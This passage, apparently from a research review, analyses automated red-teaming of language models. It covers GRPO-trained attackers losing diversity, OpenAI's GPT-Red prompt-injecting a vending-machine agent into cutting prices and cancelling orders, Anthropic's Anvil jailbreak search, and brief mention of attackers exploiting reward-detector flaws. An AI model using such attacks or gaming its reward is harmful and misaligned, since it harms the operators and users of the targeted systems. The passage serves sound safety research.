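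The targets in that study were small open models, so its 34% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 1%. But the result weakens the premise that prompted attacks are varied and almost always fail. The study also shows a risk in letting a model write the goals. For some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the model had changed important details. In one case, the detector looked for a web address inside an image, but the rewritten prompts didn't fully specify that the answer needed an image.

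## Why reinforcement learning narrows attacks

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have tended to repeat themselves since 2022, when one wrote mostly questions about being invisible. In theory, training pushes an attacker toward writing only its best prompt, because that earns the highest average reward. The theory doesn't explain how quickly the attacks narrow or which part of the training is responsible. In November 2026, Tava, at Microsoft, published two studies that examined both questions by following attackers from one update to the next.

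### Scoring each attack against its group

Both studies used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks (16 in Tava's experiments) for the same harmful request, and training compares each attack's reward with those of the rest of the group. Perez and colleagues' attacker instead learned to predict its reward, and training compared each attack's actual reward with that prediction.

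A successful attack has a reward *r* of 1, and a failed one has a reward of 0. The attack's advantage, which determines how training changes its probability, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training makes the wording of the successes more likely and the wording of the failures less likely, so the next batch resembles the successes.

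| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, while a group in which every attack succeeds or every attack fails has none.

The formula has no term for how much the successful attacks differ from each other. Suppose eight of the attacks use tactic A and eight use tactic B, and that three A attacks and one B attack succeed. The advantages of the A attacks add up to about +2.3, and those of the B attacks to about −2.3. The attacker will probably use B less often afterward, even though B produced a working attack.

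### How much variety the attackers lost

In the first study, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model that also trained during the experiment. The attacker's prompt contained a harmful request but no example attacks or tactics, so the attacker had to choose its own.

After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it hadn't trained on. Tava measured how far apart these attacks were and compared the result with the untrained attacker's. The measure is called attack diversity retention (ADR). If $d_b(u)$ is the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks on request *b* after *u* updates, then

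$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Suppose there are only two requests, and the average distance between attacks falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for one and from 0.30 to 0.20 for the other. ADR is then 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, so the attacker has kept 60% of its original spread. Because ADR compares only attacks on the same request, differences in topic between requests can't raise it.

The table shows ADR in the three runs and, in brackets, the share of requests on which the first of the eight attacks succeeded. Tava scored these attacks against the original target, so the target's own training doesn't affect the success rates.

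| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| 8 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
| 16 | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| 24 | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

All three attackers became far more successful, but their attacks lost between 37% and 39% of their diversity. In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2. A tester who measured diversity only after a short training run could conclude that reinforcement learning makes attacks more varied.

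Some of the later fall in ADR occurred because the attacks got longer. By the end of training they were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This only partly corrects for length, because most of the later attacks fell into the longest category, which had no upper limit.

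ADR also doesn't show what kind of variety the attacker has lost. Tava used an automatic labeller to sort successful attacks into seven families, such as role play and requests disguised as fiction or hypothetical questions. By the last update of run 1, the fiction family accounted for 79% of successes. In run 3 it accounted for only 32%, and three other families had 17% to 30% each. Yet both attackers had lost almost the same amount of spread. An attacker can apparently keep several tactics but write each of them more uniformly.

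The three runs agree closely, but they used the same 26 requests. Tava also stopped training after seeing that ADR had fallen below 0.75, the threshold set in advance for calling the attacks less diverse. For both reasons, the stated uncertainty is probably too small.

### Looking for the source

One possible cause of the narrowing was the target's training, since a target that learns to refuse most attacks might leave the attacker with only a few that work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by training one attacker against a target that kept learning and another against a frozen target. A third attacker faced a learning target but trained at half the usual learning rate, so its weights changed more slowly.

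| Condition | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Attack success rate, iteration 12 | Attack success rate, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Learning target, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner against the frozen target, so narrowing doesn't require the target to be trained. By iteration 24, the attacks had narrowed to nearly the same degree for all the attackers trained at the full learning rate. Halving the learning rate delayed and reduced the narrowing, but that attacker was also less successful.

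The gap at iteration 12 probably overstates how much a learning target helps, because the new run's ADR of 0.891 was unusually high. The three runs in the first study also had a learning target, and their ADR at that iteration was between 0.70 and 0.76. The frozen run was still well below all four runs with a learning target.

Each condition had only one run, and chance had a large effect early on. The learning target had its first update after iteration 2, so until then it was identical to the frozen target. Yet the two attackers' ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2.

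### Successes cluster together

Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. The new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded than if it had failed. This difference was about the same in all three conditions and didn't shrink noticeably after the target's updates.

Successful attacks were also more similar to each other than attacks in general. Tava reanalyzed all 72 updates from the first study and found this in every one, including the first. Over the first three updates, successful attacks had 73% to 87% of the spread of all attacks on the same requests, depending on the run. An attacker that only stopped writing attacks that failed would therefore have lost some variety, even without repeating any particular success.

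ADR counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. The untrained attacker failed nearly every time, so most of its initial variety was of little use to a developer. But the successful attacks also became more alike during training. Combining Tava's figures for the overall spread and for the successes suggests that the successes lost roughly 25% to 30% of their spread. This is only an estimate, because few requests had enough early successes to measure.

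Training then seems to magnify the clustering. In the run with a learning target, 83% to 88% of the attacks in the last four iterations began with the same four words, even though they were about different requests. Late in training, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others still succeeded 52% of the time.

Under the advantage formula, training would still discourage the other attacks, which work about half the time, because attacks with the common opening work slightly more often. If 85% of attacks use the common opening, the average success rate is about 60.5% and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is then about −0.17 for the other attacks and about +0.03 for those with the common opening. Tava recorded similar values during training, between −0.12 and −0.18 for the alternatives and close to zero for the common opening.

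A measure based on overlapping word sequences would have shown almost none of the narrowing. The average distance between attacks, calculated from their three-word sequences, started near its maximum and hardly changed in any condition.

Tava also checked several technical explanations for the narrowing. Each update used a random sample of at most 512 attacks to limit how much the attacker trained on any one batch, but these samples were about as varied as the full batches. Unusually large updates can't be the main cause either, because the half-rate attacker had none and still lost 29.5% of its spread. Longer attacks explain only part of the decline in each condition.

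This leaves the reward as the most likely source of the narrowing. Training rewards only successful attacks, so it shifts probability towards the kinds that succeed more often. But Tava didn't test whether attacks would stay varied under a different reward, or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. The explanation also fits poorly with the runs from the first study, where attack families that were overrepresented among the successes were hardly more likely than others to become more common in the next batch.

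The judge could also have caused the clustering. A single classifier labeled which attacks had succeeded, and nobody checked its labels. If it tends to label harmless fiction as real compliance, attacks framed as fiction will seem to work better than they do. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge would be an easy way to test this.

### What this implies for choosing exemplars

Neither study included an attacker that learns from examples in its prompt, so the following is an inference. If successful attacks cluster, any method that favors them will tend to produce a narrower range of attacks, whether it stores its feedback in weights or in a list of examples. A list chosen only for effectiveness draws from the same clusters, and the attacker imitates the examples in it. The repetition under FLIRT's scoring rule fits this explanation.

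Copying successful exemplars helps only because successful attacks cluster, so attacks that resemble earlier successes are more likely to succeed than others. This clustering also causes the narrowing, so a tester can't expect to remove it by finding a better way to rank attacks by success. Preserving variety requires a separate mechanism, such as FLIRT's diversity objective or Rainbow Teaming's separate cells.

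The two approaches may still narrow at very different rates. In Tava's experiments, each update could draw on 1,536 new attacks and changed how the attacker responded to every request. A new exemplar changes only the prompt it appears in, and a tester can undo the change by restoring the original list. To see how fast example prompting narrows, researchers could measure ADR after every 100 iterations in two FLIRT runs, one with effectiveness as the only objective and one with diversity added. The test should also include a run with a fixed list of seeds, to separate the effect of reusing successful attacks as examples from ordinary variation in the attacker's output.

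### An attacker for unfamiliar goals

NVIDIA also trained its general-purpose attacker with GRPO, but the attacks lost much less variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), successful attacks from the untrained model were only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models.

The attackers' prompts may explain the difference. Each of NVIDIA's prompts assigned a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request, and NVIDIA's researchers found that the attacks tended to use both. The 100 examples and 20 disguises allowed up to 2,000 combinations per goal. Tava's attacker received only the request and could use the same tactic every time. However, the two diversity results aren't directly comparable, because NVIDIA's attacks on a single goal could also differ in topic.

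In early experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on one goal at a time, using a simple automatic detector to provide the reward. Those attacks were less complex and more often exploited flaws in the detector. After the researchers switched to many goals and a language model as the judge, they didn't find significant examples of attacks that exploited flaws in the reward.

On goals absent from training, the average success rate rose from 20.87% for the untrained model to 37.8% for the most successful trained one. The researchers chose a different attacker as the best overall, using a small validation set of familiar goals, and it reached only 29% on the unfamiliar ones. A developer facing a new kind of attack wouldn't know in advance which attacker would do better.

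The attacker did best on familiar goals after three passes through the training data, but its success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier. It may have begun to specialize in the goals it was training on, and a diversity score calculated separately for each goal wouldn't detect that narrowing.

In one set-up, the researchers' diversity reward made the successful attacks more varied than even the untrained model's, though success on familiar goals fell slightly. Adding the reward to the settings that had worked best without it made training collapse.

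The design of that reward could be part of the problem. It gave a new attack a higher score the more the attack differed from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks, but it didn't compare new attacks with each other. If the trained attacker finds an attack very unlike anything in the fixed set and writes it 100 times, all 100 copies get the same high diversity reward. The reward therefore moves the attacker away from its original attacks, but doesn't stop it from settling on one new attack. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward avoids this problem by comparing each attack with everything the attacker has written during training.

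### Red teaming at the large laboratories

OpenAI introduced *GPT-Red* in July 2026 as its strongest automated red-teaming model. It learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a prompt injection, while a varied group of target models earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

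GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also succeeded in more of ten data-theft scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack, and it used fewer tokens. This second result is another comparison between training and prompting, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had any successful attacks to imitate.

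In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tested its attacks on a simulated version of the agent, revised them based on its responses, and then used the successful ones against the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI argues that GPT-Red has to find "stronger and more diverse attacks" as the targets improve, but it reports no measure of diversity. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, so the training can produce new kinds of attack. That doesn't show how varied the attacks are overall, because an attacker could keep replacing old tricks with new ones and never use many at once.

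In Tava's experiments, a learning target only delayed the narrowing, which gives some reason to doubt that one is enough to prevent it. This doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, because Tava's target received very short updates and more than half of the training attacks still succeeded against it at the end, so the attacker never had to give up its main tactic. GPT-Red faced many targets and a much wider range of scenarios.

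OpenAI's safety results are also harder to interpret without figures on the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is strong evidence of robustness if the attacks covered many tactics, but if they covered only a few, the model may have learned mainly to resist those. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol would be a harder test, as it was when Samvelyan and colleagues attacked their safety-trained model again.

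Google has experimented with automating red teaming through evolutionary search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers improved both the probes and the attacks on them with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs and keep promising versions. They describe the results as early but positive. AlphaEvolve stores its progress in a collection of programs, so it resembles the growing attack collections more than it resembles reinforcement learning.

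*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) evaluates how severe jailbreaks of Google's newer model are and how well the model resists them, with separate results for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. Severity is different from diversity, since an evaluation can find one very severe jailbreak without showing how many different ones exist.

Anthropic announced Anvil in November 2026. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe it as a system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks on its own and to design better safeguards. Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news article. In biosecurity, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. In cybersecurity, it broke through the safeguards in all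 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Those figures measure severity, speed and the number of requests, and they show that Anvil can find a serious weakness quickly. That is especially valuable when people struggle to find any. In one earlier contest, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a biosecurity classifier and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. But 24 successes could come from 24 different weaknesses or from a single weakness that applies everywhere, and a developer would need to fix the two cases very differently.
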